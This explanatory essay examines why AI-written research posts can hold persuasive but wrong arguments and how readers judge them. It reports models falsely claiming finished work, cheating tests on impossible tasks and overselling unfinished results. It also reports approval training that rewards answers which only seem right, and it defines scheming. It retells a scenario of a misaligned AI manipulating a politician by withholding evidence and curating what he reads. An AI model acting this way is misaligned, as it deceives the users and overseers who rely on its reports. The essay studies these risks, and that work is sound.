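# Persuasive but wrong arguments in research posts written by AI

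## What the worry is and how readers judge an argument

A research post is a forum post, blog essay, report or preprint that argues for a conclusion to inform what other people believe. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of them. Language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained to produce text, such as Claude and GPT, now draft many research posts and write some of them entirely. People make mistakes too, but the worry is that a mistaken argument from a model will mislead more readers than the same mistake from a person would, because readers learned to judge arguments by reading people and their habits may fail on machine writing.

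The worry is about persuasive but wrong arguments. Such an argument convinces a competent reader even though its conclusion is false or does not follow, whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

### An invented example

Suppose the following paragraph sits in the middle of a long post on animal welfare, and a model wrote it.

> Bees avoid hot feeders, but many will land on one if it holds stronger sugar water, and the hotter the feeder, the more sugar it takes to attract them. A simple reflex would not change with the reward like this. The bee is weighing the heat against the sugar, and to do that it has to register the heat as bad. We ordinarily use "suffering" to mean a state that an animal registers as bad and works to escape. So bees suffer, and charities that work on farm animals should count them.

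Even if the experiments are also real and the links lead to them, the paragraph fails because it uses "registers as bad" in two senses. At first the phrase means only that heat makes the bee less likely to land, because something in its nervous system goes down with heat and up with sugar, and behaviour follows the total. A chess program does something similar when it gives up a knight to win a queen, and few people think it minds losing the knight. One sentence later, the phrase means that the state feels bad to the bee. The experiments support only the first meaning, so the conclusion depends on the two going together, which the author never argues for. Bees may well suffer, but the paragraph gives much less reason to think so than it seems to.

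Philosophers call this equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a standard example, which concludes that death is happiness because each is "the end of life". The error is easy to spot there because the conclusion is absurd and the two meanings of "end", a stopping and a purpose, are far apart. In the bee paragraph, the conclusion is plausible, the meanings are close, and the reader has already accepted the experiments before reaching the bad step. The entry's working definition of a fallacy, an argument that "seems to be better than it really is", fits that paragraph well.

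Questions about bees are also hard to check, meaning that there is no clear test of the answer and human judgement errs in systematic ways. Both conditions matter, because people can judge some things reliably without a clear test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute about using AI to do AI safety research, gives the example of whether a photograph contains a bus, which people judge reliably though nobody can write down exact criteria for it. Its historical example of flawed judgement is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, made a similar distinction when it chose problems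 for an automated researcher. It preferred ones where a public benchmark could measure success, since flawed human judgement can let errors through elsewhere. Many research posts are about matters with no such benchmark.

The bee paragraph differs from other kinds of bad text that people often complain about alongside it. One is the fabricated fact, such as an invented citation or figure. A reader can catch a fabricated fact by looking it up, but looking up the claims in the bee paragraph would only increase the reader's confidence. The two problems can overlap, since an argument may depend on a fabricated fact. Another kind is the deliberate lie. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely stated that it had finished in 29% of samples. That statement contradicts what the model had or hadn't just done, whereas the bee paragraph's author might defend every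 sentence in good faith.

Filler is a separate problem from persuasive but wrong arguments. In the discussion around *midtermist12's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant complains of AI spam with "zero substance or value" that is "superficially well written and structured". Filler wastes the reader's time but mostly leaves beliefs unchanged. The two problems are connected because readers learn to recognise filler by its flavour and skip it. Another comment in the same discussion accepts flavour as a fair way to decide what to read, but objects to marking a text down for its origin after reading and evaluating it. Readers who skim for filler would not skip the bee paragraph, so they would have to evaluate its argument.

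### Four origins

The same paragraph could come about in four ways, and the page would look identical.

A wrong argument could be an honest mistake, in which the model or the person using it ran two meanings together without noticing. People also do this without AI, and one case shows how hard it can be to tell what the AI added. Croissanthology (2026) argued in *Solar storms*, a March post on the forum LessWrong, that a very large solar storm could destroy the big transformers on which power grids depend, which take two to four years to build, and that blocking devices at about $500,000 each could protect them. The author thanked Claude Opus 4.6 for much of the research. Jeffrey Heninger, a commenter who had worked on fusion plasma physics, showed the post to a friend who studies space plasmas and reported that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". For example, the post said that the direction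 of the magnetic field in an ejection from the sun is a coin flip, when researchers can work out much of it in advance. Heninger agreed that solar activity can have major effects on the grid. Croissanthology, who had started out knowing almost nothing about the subject, replied that using Google to find sources would not have produced fewer errors, and that the real mistake was not emailing any experts. That may be right, but a single post can't show whether there would have been fewer errors without AI.

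Training for approval could also have produced the bee paragraph. Developers train models partly on ratings: people, or another model that imitates their ratings, score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This rewards correct answers when raters can recognize them, but on hard-to-check questions they often can't, and then it also rewards answers that only seem right. For example, one draft about the bees might include the admission that nobody knows how to get from weighing to feeling, while another skips that gap. If raters find the second draft more convincing, training pushes the model toward skipping such gaps, even though nobody wanted a misleading paragraph. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the errors left after such training will resemble the ones people fail to spot, which is one of several reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to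 catch.

A persuasive but wrong argument may also have been written to order, as when a campaigner who has already decided that bees suffer asks a model for the best case. Joe Weisenthal of Bloomberg has said that being able to get "a cogent-sounding argument in favor of virtually any position" from an LLM left him cynical about debate. Jerusalem Demsas replied in The Argument's *Who is arguing for?*. She agreed that AI has cut the link between good writing and good thinking, but held that public argument is for the silent audience, who see each case meet the strongest reply and judge between them. She expects the arguments themselves to make the difference if everyone's prose is cogent. A reader objected in the comments that models are very good at prose that "superficially appears to hold together", which makes it harder to say exactly where an argument goes wrong. The reader added that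 hiding flaws this way used to be a rare skill, and now anyone can have it on demand.

Demsas's answer seems sound when someone replies to the argument. A newspaper column on tax policy will get several replies, but a 6,000-word post on insect sentience may get two comments, neither about the step that fails. Readers then see an argument built to support a chosen conclusion, with no rebuttal.

The last possibility is that a model has aims of its own and writes a bad argument on purpose, for instance to persuade its developers that its successor is safe. Bowkis and colleagues call an AI agent scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Such a model could mislead readers without stating anything false, just by leaving out the one study that contradicts its conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues set this case aside because they think research by models with no hidden aims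 could already be badly misleading.

The right remedy for a wrong argument depends on how the error arose, even though the reader can't see that. An honest mistake may fall anywhere in a text, so checking a few claims at random has a fair chance of finding signs of a problem. Random checks are less effective when the argument was written to support a conclusion chosen in advance, because its main defect is often what the author left out. If approval training is the cause, the remaining errors are likely to be where checkers don't look.

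### What readers use to protect themselves

Readers have never been able to check every claim themselves, but what they learn about a source can give them reason to believe or doubt what it says. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can reasonably decide which of two experts to believe while remaining a novice. He compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. In another of his examples, someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed hears a voice describing the passing traffic. They have some reason to believe the voice until they open their eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

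Anything a reader uses to avoid being misled counts here as a reader defence, whether it looks at the source, the text or the reader's own reactions. There are eight main ones:

- The author's record. A writer who has been right before, or who has a reputation to lose, gets more trust than a stranger, though a record is only useful to readers who find out how the earlier claims turned out, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found for AI advice.
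- Quality of prose. Clear writing used to be decent evidence of clear thinking, and this is the link that Demsas thinks AI has cut.
- Visible effort. A long post with charts once meant that somebody had cared enough to spend weeks on the question.
- Detail and citations. Specifics give critics something to attack, so a bluffer had reason to avoid them. Models supply them cheaply.
- The chance to question the author. A reader can ask how the author knows something and judge the answer, which works best when the text is testimony, a statement that a person offers as their own belief and can be held to.
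- Checking claims. The reader follows the links, redoes the sums or tests the load-bearing step, and pays for it in time.
- The verdict of other readers. Votes, comments and reviews pool many people's checking, unless the errors are correlated, meaning that the reviewers share the same mistake and their agreement adds little.
- Declining to be moved. The reader finds no fault in the argument and keeps the old belief anyway.

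Readers used several of these under *Solar Storms*. One assumed from the authoritative style that the author was an expert, and the only warning they noticed was the thanks to Claude at the end. Another asked how the post had been fact-checked. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, judged the post from a sample of its claims. Amateurs had already found serious misstatements in the easiest places to check, so Gwern argued that the harder engineering claims deserved no confidence. Gwern added that vetting a text which mixes human and machine work to an unknown degree can take as much effort as writing it from scratch. If that is generally true, checking is not a practical defence for anyone who reads more than a few posts a week, and they have to rely more on the last item on the list.

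Scott Alexander (2013) makes the case for that last defence, which sounds like stubbornness, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct too, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, each of whom seemed to have practically proved a theory that contradicted the others. One, for example, read the story of Noah's Flood as a memory of the loss of Atlantis, while another read it as a record of a shift in the Earth's orbit. So in ancient history, Alexander's feeling that a theory had been proved was no evidence that it was true, and he decided to believe the professors and stop listening to arguments.

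He calls this the correct Bayesian response. A reader who meets a convincing argument for a claim should multiply their prior odds on the claim by the ratio of how often true claims get an argument that convincing to how often false claims do. Suppose a reader gives a strange claim a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. If 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones come with arguments this good, the ratio is 4, the odds become 4 to 9, and the reader should now give the claim about a 31% chance. If 80% of false claims also come with arguments this good, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 10%.

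Being persuaded by an argument is evidence for its claim only to the extent that arguments for true claims persuade better than arguments for false ones. This difference is called the truth advantage. A tool that writes a strong case for any conclusion on request would push the truth advantage toward zero, at least among posts by people who use it that way.

Alexander says he trusts his own reasoning in most cases and reserves this refusal for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. A reader who rejects every strange claim also rejects the true ones, and he is glad that some people never learn the habit, because they are the ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. He admires the compromise in medicine, where doctors ignore exciting single studies and wait for institutions to evaluate the evidence. Most research posts have no such institutions to evaluate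 them.

The argument in the comments on *Solar Storms* led to the same conclusion. One commenter said they generally don't update their beliefs at all on a post once they learn that an LLM did much of the research or writing. Another thought this couldn't be right. The post mentions that twelve South African transformers reportedly failed after storms in 2003, and they thought reading this should make a reader consider the failures at least somewhat more likely. Both have a point. Refusing to update discards real information, but how much to discount the post depends on error rates that neither commenter had.

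### What the evidence has to settle

The first question is whether errors in AI-written arguments mislead readers more than human errors do. Answering it requires comparing the two on similar claims, because a list of AI errors would look bad whatever the human rate was. The second is which of the eight defences still work on AI-written text, and for which readers. A defence can fail by letting bad arguments through or by keeping good ones out. The third is which safeguards help. Candidates include labels on AI text, vouching (a named person takes responsibility for every claim, whoever wrote it), and AI reviewers (language models asked to find the faults in a text before people rely on it).

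## Arguments that AI errors are harder to catch than human ones

Bowkis and colleagues argue in detail that reviewers will miss more of the errors in AI research than in human research. They focus on alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Many AI companies plan to have AI agents do a growing share of this research. It would produce a safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model has no hidden aims. If the estimate is good enough, that model would be used to assess the one after it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human alignment research also contains unnoticed errors, but they give five reasons to expect the problem to be worse in AI research.

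### Five reasons

One argument is that training a model to win raters' approval leaves it with the mistakes they miss. People learn from approval too, since an author who gets a bad argument past reviewers has some reason to use it again. The difference is one of degree, because a human author gets perhaps a few hundred such reactions in a career, while developers can train a model on far more.

Models may also make mistakes that people rarely make. Suppose an AI agent sets up a test of whether a model will pursue hidden aims when it has the chance. The agent might save the test in a file called scheming_test.py, and the model being tested could read the name and behave well because of it. The mistake is easy to fix, but a reviewer might never look at file names because a human colleague would be unlikely to make a mistake there. Similarly, a research post might give the season, sample size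 and statistical test of a bee experiment correctly but name the wrong species. Few readers would check the species, because people who know that much about an experiment seldom get it wrong. Some odd mistakes are glaring, but raters would notice those, so training should remove them first and leave the inconspicuous ones.

The third reason is correlated errors. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an AI agent has written ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is safe. Someone who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be very confident. But all ten might assume the persona selection model, the theory that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers fail. Suppose each paper had a 20% chance of being wrong for reasons of its own. All ten would then be wrong about one time in ten million. If they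 all depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, they would all be wrong at least one time in five. This overconfidence can arise even if no single paper contains a blunder, because the person or model combining the papers can wrongly treat them as independent.

People make correlated errors too. Before 2008, analysts priced bundles of mortgages using correlations from years when house prices only rose, and their models failed together when prices fell. AI adds more sources of correlation, since copies of one model share their training data and whatever biases the training rewarded. Readers can also miss this correlation. If four people post that insects probably suffer, a reader would normally count that as some agreement, but it is closer to one opinion if all four asked the same model.

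AI agents can write more papers than people can, so there are more errors in total and reviewers have less time to check each paper. More papers also means more hidden connections between them, which makes their findings harder to combine. Reviewers could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but then they would be trusting its judgement.

Finally, some arguments may be impossible for people to follow. A very capable model might use concepts that no human has, or rules of thumb learned from patterns in huge amounts of data. This matters more for the safety of future systems than for research posts, because a post that nobody can follow will persuade few people. It could still matter when a readable post depends on a result that people can't follow.

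Bowkis and colleagues support these reasons with examples but don't compare AI papers with human ones. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. They also cite a report by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of models overselling unfinished work. They add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and conclude only that AI-written alignment research could contain more errors after human review than equivalent human research does.

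### How far this carries to other subjects

Alignment research is unusual because its mistakes may come to light too late. Physicists believed in the aether for decades before experiments corrected them. Iteration works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, researchers may discover that a safety assessment was too optimistic only by releasing a dangerous model. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note to colleagues at the same institute, Charlie Griffin treats this as the key difference from other AI research. Researchers making a model more capable can usually try something, see what happens and adjust.

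Few research posts carry that risk. If charities act on a wrong post about bees, they waste some money and can change course later. But they may never learn that they should, since no future observation will plainly show that bees don't suffer. Feedback can therefore be missing even on subjects where mistakes do little harm. Approval training, odd mistakes, correlated errors and volume come from how developers make and use models, so they should affect posts on any subject. How much damage they do depends on how soon evidence from outside the argument would expose the error.

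The effect of these errors also depends on how readers respond. People who know that many AI-written papers are subtly wrong, but don't know which, can give each one little weight. A million such papers might then change their views no more than a few thousand human ones would. These readers would pick up few false beliefs but miss most of what the good papers could teach them. That would be wasteful, but much safer than the confident error that Bowkis and colleagues fear. However, readers can only discount AI-written papers this way if they know which papers AI wrote and roughly how often those papers are wrong.

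### Whether accuracy keeps up with persuasiveness

Even if all five reasons are correct and errors in AI writing are harder to catch, readers could still be better off with AI authors if those authors made fewer errors. An invented example shows the tradeoff.

Suppose 30 of 100 arguments by human authors are sound. Readers find 80% of the 30 sound arguments convincing, which is 24, and 20% of the 70 unsound ones, which is 14. An argument that convinces a reader is therefore sound 24 times out of 38, or 63% of the time. The other rows of the table are for different authors.

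| Authors | Sound arguments out of 100 | Sound and convincing | Unsound and convincing | Share of convincing arguments that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 30 | 24 (80% of 30) | 14 (20% of 70) | 63% |
| AI, no more accurate, with more convincing errors | 30 | 24 (80% of 30) | 42 (60% of 70) | 36% |
| AI, more accurate, with more convincing errors | 60 | 48 (80% of 60) | 24 (60% of 40) | 67% |

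In the middle row, a reader who believes the arguments that seem convincing is right 36% of the time, barely better than the 30% they would get by believing arguments at random. In the last row, the writers' greater accuracy makes up for the loss. Unsound arguments now convince three times as often, which cuts the odds that a convincing argument is sound to a third of what they were. To compensate, the writers' own odds of being right have to triple, which means going from 30 sound arguments in 100 to about 56.

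Even when accuracy does rise that far, the reader's judgement adds less. With human authors, 30% of all arguments were sound, compared with 63% of those the reader accepted. In the last row, the share rises only from 60% to 67%, so the reader is mostly relying on the author being right and would do nearly as well by believing everything. Readers also accept 24 unsound arguments per hundred they read, up from 14, though they accept twice as many sound ones.

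A reader can't tell from the page which row they are in. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in the journal Philosophy & Technology, describes the result as undercutting defeat. An undercutting fact removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false, as when the listener in Goldman's parked car learns that the person describing the traffic is blindfolded. The paper argues that if convincing arguments for false claims become common, people lose much of their reason to hold beliefs they formed by following arguments. That argument depends on a forecast that AI will become far more persuasive than people without becoming reliably truthful. Its conclusion would fit the middle row but be much too pessimistic for the last.

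The dispute is therefore about whether accuracy will rise as fast as persuasiveness. One reason for optimism is that models have become better at research. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic wrote that during 2025 Claude had come to write almost all of his team's research code, and that Claude models had begun to pass the team's interview on research brainstorming. He also thought that fuzzier work, such as judging which research is worth doing, might be the bottleneck.

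Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) describes how developers might train for accuracy. Graders would score how well a model updates on evidence and whether it finds the important uncertainties, without needing to know the right answer. To keep graders from rewarding answers they agree with, developers would use questions on which graders have few opinions, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal. Developers would then train several models in slightly different ways and have them debate one another. To test the method, they could withhold everything after 2020 from the training data and see whether the models predict later events or rediscover later results.

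Clymer would let the models keep some biases as long as they reach better conclusions than people otherwise would. He grants that the plan fails if a model is really trying to please its graders or has aims of its own. A commenter wrote that critics who call AI research "slop" mean work that is "very subtly bad in a way that is difficult to distinguish from quality work". The commenter found LLMs hard to use for mathematics and unusual algorithms because finding and fixing their mistakes seemed to take longer than starting from scratch. Clymer replied that models trained to look for subtle mistakes would find them, to the extent that people can identify such mistakes.

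Training can directly reward a model only for catching the errors that graders catch, and graders miss many errors on hard-to-check questions. Tests on withheld data could show that a model is accurate on questions with known answers, but they can't show that this accuracy extends to questions like whether bees suffer. It may well extend, since careful reasoning helps with both, but that would need a separate argument.

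### Counting the bad arguments

Some people think the odds are far worse than in the table. Leike's earlier post *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) proposed building a model just good enough to help solve alignment. One commenter argued this by asking readers to imagine every possible text of 10,000 bits, about the length of a long paragraph. Perhaps 2²⁰⁰ of them are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ of those would actually work. A promising proposal picked at random would then have about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of working. Training a model only to produce proposals that look promising does nothing to find the ones that work, so something else must steer it towards them.

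Another commenter made the same point without the invented numbers. Each complicated requirement on a ten-page document rules out nearly all of the documents that remain. Requiring a document to be good as well as look good adds one more requirement, so far fewer documents will meet both than will look good.

An opponent replied that this applies equally to human authors. Most of the convincing documents a person could write are also wrong, yet good research by people is much more common than one proposal in 10³⁰. The opponent also argued that the count misses what matters, because it barely changes between a careless reviewer and a very careful but imperfect one. This seems right about the count on its own, since nobody writes by picking at random from all the convincing texts. How often an author is right depends on how they decide what to write, and the table's figures of 30 and 60 sound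 arguments are guesses about how often that process gets things right.

Defenders of the counting argument expect people to do better than the count suggests because authors can see how they reached their own conclusions, and a good author can show that reasoning to readers who know to look for it. They argued that faking a whole line of thought is harder for a person than faking a conclusion, but that a model may reason so differently from people that writing out a human-looking line of thought is easier for it than following one. Another commenter added that human proposals contain honest mistakes, but that nobody has selected them for looking right while being wrong.

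With that addition, the worry again depends on approval training and is only as strong as that training. As one participant pointed out, a model that simply imitates existing research should have about the same problem that human research already has. Current models learn first from human text and then from ratings, so they probably fall somewhere between a pure imitator and a model trained only for approval. The size of the effect has to be measured by experiment, because counting texts can't show it.

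People in the thread also disagreed about how much careful review would help. The opponent thought that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the reviewer takes a quick look, but that good work soon becomes easier when reviewers take their time and well-informed critics point out holes. In reply, the commenter who brought up the 10,000-bit texts guessed that 2³⁰⁰ proposals would survive a glance during training, 2²⁵⁰ would survive a day's thought by a top researcher, and 2¹⁵⁰, still far more than 2¹⁰⁰, would survive five years of it. Both sides agreed that longer scrutiny removes bad arguments, but most research posts get only a quick look.

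Leike doubted that unaided reviewers could reject every bad proposal, which simple training on their ratings would require. He was optimistic that an AI assistant that pointed out flaws could help them catch ones they could never have found themselves. Researchers have since tested several versions of this idea, including debate between AIs.

Another exchange in the thread, about cryptography, suggests that how well people recognise a good argument depends on the subject. The opponent argued that a good cipher is plainly easier to recognise than to invent. A critic replied that designing AES, a widely used cipher, may have taken a tenth as much effort as learning which attacks a cipher must resist, and that nobody can yet prove AES is secure. The critic added that philosophy might be the better comparison.

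### Which posts the worry fits

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, sorted research into three kinds by how people evaluate it in his 2025 essay on automating alignment research. In "number go up" work, a clear figure, such as how well a model predicts internet text, shows whether a result is an improvement. In normal science, such as biology or physics, people also have to judge whether an experiment was good and what it means, but further experiments and mathematics settle many disagreements. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, people think and argue without ever seeing the answer. Carlsmith considers the human record of judging normal science fairly strong and that of judging conceptual research pretty weak, because disagreements about conceptual questions are so widespread and last so long.

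The concern that AI errors are harder to catch applies least to posts that report a measurement anyone can repeat. If a post claims that a change to some code makes it run 12% faster, a reader can run the code to check. Even when the measurement is correct, its interpretation can still be wrong, for example if an author treats a higher score on an honesty test as proof that a model is honest.

*Solar Storms*, the post on power grids, was mostly normal science. The errors in its plasma physics were hard for anyone but the right expert to catch, so catching them depended on such an expert seeing the post. One did, because a commenter happened to know a researcher in the field.

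The bee paragraph is harder to classify. Its experiments are normal science and anyone can look them up, but the step from bees weighing heat against sugar to bees suffering is conceptual. Many persuasive posts probably contain pages of checkable material and a single conceptual step near the end. The kind of claim the conclusion depends on therefore matters more than the kind that makes up most of the post.

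AI authors may still not be much worse than human ones at conceptual work, because people are also bad at catching each other's conceptual errors, so the human baseline is low. In April 2025, Carlsmith judged the best models decent at philosophy and better than most smart undergraduates. He also thought conceptual work might be easier to automate than experimental work, because it doesn't have to wait for a laboratory.

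AI errors could still be harder to catch when readers can't judge an argument and have to rely on what they know about its author. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who can't tell whether a string theory textbook is accurate can still ask who wrote it. People often have good evidence that a colleague was honestly trying to get the answer right, and they rely on it most when the work is hard to judge. They have less evidence of this kind about a model. Researchers can collect some by studying how a model behaves on questions with known answers or by examining its internal workings, and Carlsmith hopes that AI agents doing ordinary experimental research will speed this up. The reader of a forum post usually has none of this evidence and may not know which model helped with the post.

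### A well-meaning AI that is wrong

The arguments so far concern individual papers and posts. In a stronger version, alignment succeeds and a very capable AI honestly wants to help people, but it reaches a wrong answer in moral philosophy and convinces nearly everyone. This could plausibly happen if a developer who wanted better moral philosophy had a model write arguments and paid professional philosophers to grade them. The model would learn to write what philosophers find persuasive. That overlaps with what is true, but nobody knows by how much, and no experiment could reveal the difference. If people then used the model's conclusions to decide, for example, which beings count morally, they might build institutions around the mistake, and later generations couldn't easily undo them.

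One suggested remedy is to penalise a model whenever it persuades graders of something provably false, in the hope that it becomes worse at persuading people of falsehoods in general. But the provable cases come from mathematics and similar fields, so a model might learn to be careful only in those fields.

When people got moral questions wrong in the past, others usually disagreed and sometimes won in the end. If an AI's mistaken argument convinces everyone, nobody is left to disagree. People already follow mistaken moral arguments, and advice from an AI that reasons better than they do should improve matters on average. That would meet Clymer's standard of doing better than people would otherwise do, but it would not make the remaining errors easier to catch. A well-meaning AI could guard against this by saying how unsure it is and giving the best case against its own view, and a developer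 could train it to do both. However, graders would then have to recognise the best opposing case, which is hard for the same reasons.

One system also seems unlikely to persuade everybody. People have long heard good arguments against their moral and political views without converging, and rival models would offer rebuttals. *Sophistry on steroids* (2025), a philosophical article, holds that some worries about persuasive AI may be overblown. Its main concern is that a few powerful actors could dominate what it calls the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on in public debate. They would not need extraordinary persuasive power to do this. If most posts about a moral question came from three companies' models that had all learned the same bias, readers would see plenty of disagreement, but all of it would rest on the same mistake.

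### A misaligned AI that people have reason to trust

The other strong version of the argument does not assume that the AI means well. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, asks readers not to picture a salesman, and its central example is a busy politician whose AI wants to turn them against a longtime adviser. The AI has given excellent advice for months, and the one time the politician ignored it, on an infrastructure bill, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI reports that the adviser is disloyal. The politician also sees a think tank's graphs showing that the adviser's foreign policy has gone badly, and receives angry letters from voters, but both the graphs and the letters come at least partly from AI. When the politician asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives the weakest one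 available. The politician has no special reason to be suspicious, because the AI's earlier claims were just as surprising and turned out to be true.

Much of this persuasion would work by leaving out evidence, without stating anything false. The post limits the claim to only slightly outlandish beliefs, and expresses doubt that an AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3. The scenario also makes a worst-case assumption about whether developers can train a model to have the goals they intend.

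The author answers three objections. The first is that if governments are slow to adopt AI, it will have no one to persuade, but staff in several governments already use it to summarise bills and prepare for debates. The second is that people resist beliefs that go against their interests. Here, though, their interests favour believing the AI, because it is their most useful adviser and anyone who double-checks it will fall behind rivals who don't. The third is that someone who knows the truth may speak up. The author doubts this will help, since people have often kept false beliefs when others tried to correct them, and an AI that sorts a politician's reading can bury the correction.

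The second answer may be too hasty. Politicians already work with technical advisers who know far more than they do and exaggerate the threats in their own field. These advisers have influence, but politicians learn to discount what they say on some subjects. They could learn to do the same with an AI, unless it were so much better than any human adviser that they would lose too much by discounting its advice. The scenario is most convincing for an AI that capable.

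If an AI did want to mislead people on one question, it would have good reason to be right about everything else, so the table of convincing arguments would be a poor guide to the danger. If, for example, 98 of its 100 arguments were sound, readers who trusted all of them would be right 98% of the time. But that record would not help them judge the two arguments the AI cared about.

Developers and governments would have to take most of the suggested precautions, such as having AIs with conflicting goals check each other's claims, preventing copies of a model from sharing a large memory, and offering a model rewards for admitting to a lie. A second AI would help only if exposing the first served its goals and it had access to what the first had left out. The author also doubts that training a model to seek the truth would be enough, because a model already trying to deceive people would have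 kept that aim through earlier safety training.

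## What a reader loses when no person stands behind the text

Several of the eight reader defences work only if a text has an author. Readers check a writer's track record, ask how the writer knows something, or assume that a careful person must have thought of the obvious objection. When a model drafts a post, there may be no such person, and philosophers and forum users disagree about how much the reader loses.

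### The testimony argument

TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the reader loses nearly everything. The argument has four steps:

1. When people read each other's words, they care about the thinking behind the words, often more than about the words themselves.
2. LLM text, at least as of 2025, does not have that kind of thinking behind it.
3. LLM text therefore can't do the job in communication that human writing does.
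4. So nobody should share it as though a person wrote it, and readers shouldn't read it that way.

TsviBT argues that readers need to know what sort of process produced a text, because most of what people tell each other is difficult to verify. This responds to the objection that readers only ever see the text, so it is hard to see why the process would matter if two people arrived at identical texts in different ways.

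How much a reader loses depends on the text. A commenter imagined two posts, one giving a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers, and the other giving Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. If a model had produced both, the number would be worth just as much, because anyone can run the calculation, but the accounts would be worthless. The bee paragraph is somewhere in between. Readers can evaluate its reasoning themselves, but they depend on the author to have described the experiments fairly and to have mentioned any that point the other way.

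Much of the discussion was about whether models think. One commenter pointed out that a model given a hard enough task will run code, correct itself and look things up. TsviBT replied that models lack the deeper process that creates new concepts.

The conclusion holds whoever is right about this. Even if Claude has a mind and believes every word of the bee paragraph, someone who posts it under their own name hasn't told readers what they themselves believe. The top comment under *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes this point, and another notes that hiring a human ghostwriter to expand a rough draft would be nearly as bad. Ghostwriters have minds, but they cost too much for this to have been a common problem. The comment announcing that LessWrong had curated the essay, meaning picked it out for its readers, also says that the essay doesn't depend on its strong claims about minds, and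 that most of its reasons would still apply if models became more truthful.

The argument depends on the claim that readers rely on statements they can't check, and that this works because somebody answers for those statements. TsviBT describes several ways this works. People who assert something stake some reputation on it, and others remember how reliable they were on that subject. Readers can ask what a term means, what the author is least sure of and which possibilities the author rejected. They can also trace a claim to its origin. If Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, these seem like two separate complaints until someone asks and finds that both heard it from Eve. Models tend to produce unsourced summaries of what people generally say, so two posts can repeat the same mistake without a common source that anyone can trace.

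Without the claim about minds, the argument doesn't show that LLM text can never do the job of human writing, because a person can adopt a text as their own. TsviBT grants that the objection weakens the more someone changes a model's draft, but doubts that there is a good reason to start with one, because a poster who hasn't investigated the draft's surprising claims doesn't know enough to post them, and one who has could write something better. If nothing in the draft is surprising, there is little reason to post it. Commenters objected that writing readable prose is a separate skill, which some people who have done the investigating lack. Another pointed out that when a person posts a model's summary and adds that they reviewed it closely and think it is good, the added statement is testimony. The argument still supports a rule against passing off a model's text as one's own belief, and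 LessWrong's later policy on AI writing builds on that rule.

### Approving a sentence and composing one

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, doubts that close review is enough. In July 2026 he explained on his blog why he doesn't want AI-written emails about philosophy and why philosophy journals should reject AI-written papers. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, on Daily Nous, reproduces much of the argument.

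Nobody has time to evaluate every paper in full, so readers look for signs that one is worth the effort, such as publication in a good journal. Schwitzgebel thinks expert authorship is another such sign, because experts choose words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of. He gives two reasons why reading a model's draft and endorsing every word isn't the same as writing it. People easily accept an approximate word in a finished sentence, even if they would have looked for a better one when writing it themselves. Experts also can't check a draft against everything that guides their own choice of words, because they don't know all of it.

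The phrase "registers as bad" in the bee paragraph shows how this could happen. Someone writing the paragraph has to describe what a bee does when it weighs heat against sugar, and may notice that any description the experiments justify is too weak to support the conclusion. Someone who only approves the paragraph may miss this, because the phrase already seems to fit both the experiments and the conclusion.

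Grunewald, who has published research on AI chip smuggling, asked Claude Fable 5 for a short paragraph introducing the subject and found something wrong with nearly every sentence (*Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive*, 2026). For instance, Claude wrote that chips are easy to smuggle partly because they are compact. Chips are compact, but smugglers usually move whole servers, which aren't, and they mostly relabel the goods and ship them openly, so size hardly matters. Claude also gave a range of estimates, from tens of thousands of chips a year to perhaps more than a hundred thousand. Such estimates exist, but Grunewald considers the low ones almost certainly wrong. He thinks he would have missed most of these problems if he hadn't known the subject, but that writing the paragraph himself would have made him notice where he was confused.

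This example is one paragraph written from a one-line request, and the expert who criticized it was looking for faults. He didn't check a human-written introduction the same way, and one might also have come out badly. Some of his complaints are about vagueness. He also admits that the low estimates may be partly his fault, since his 2023 report underestimated future smuggling by about a factor of ten and the model may have learned from it. The paragraph is still a good example of sentences that a non-expert would approve.

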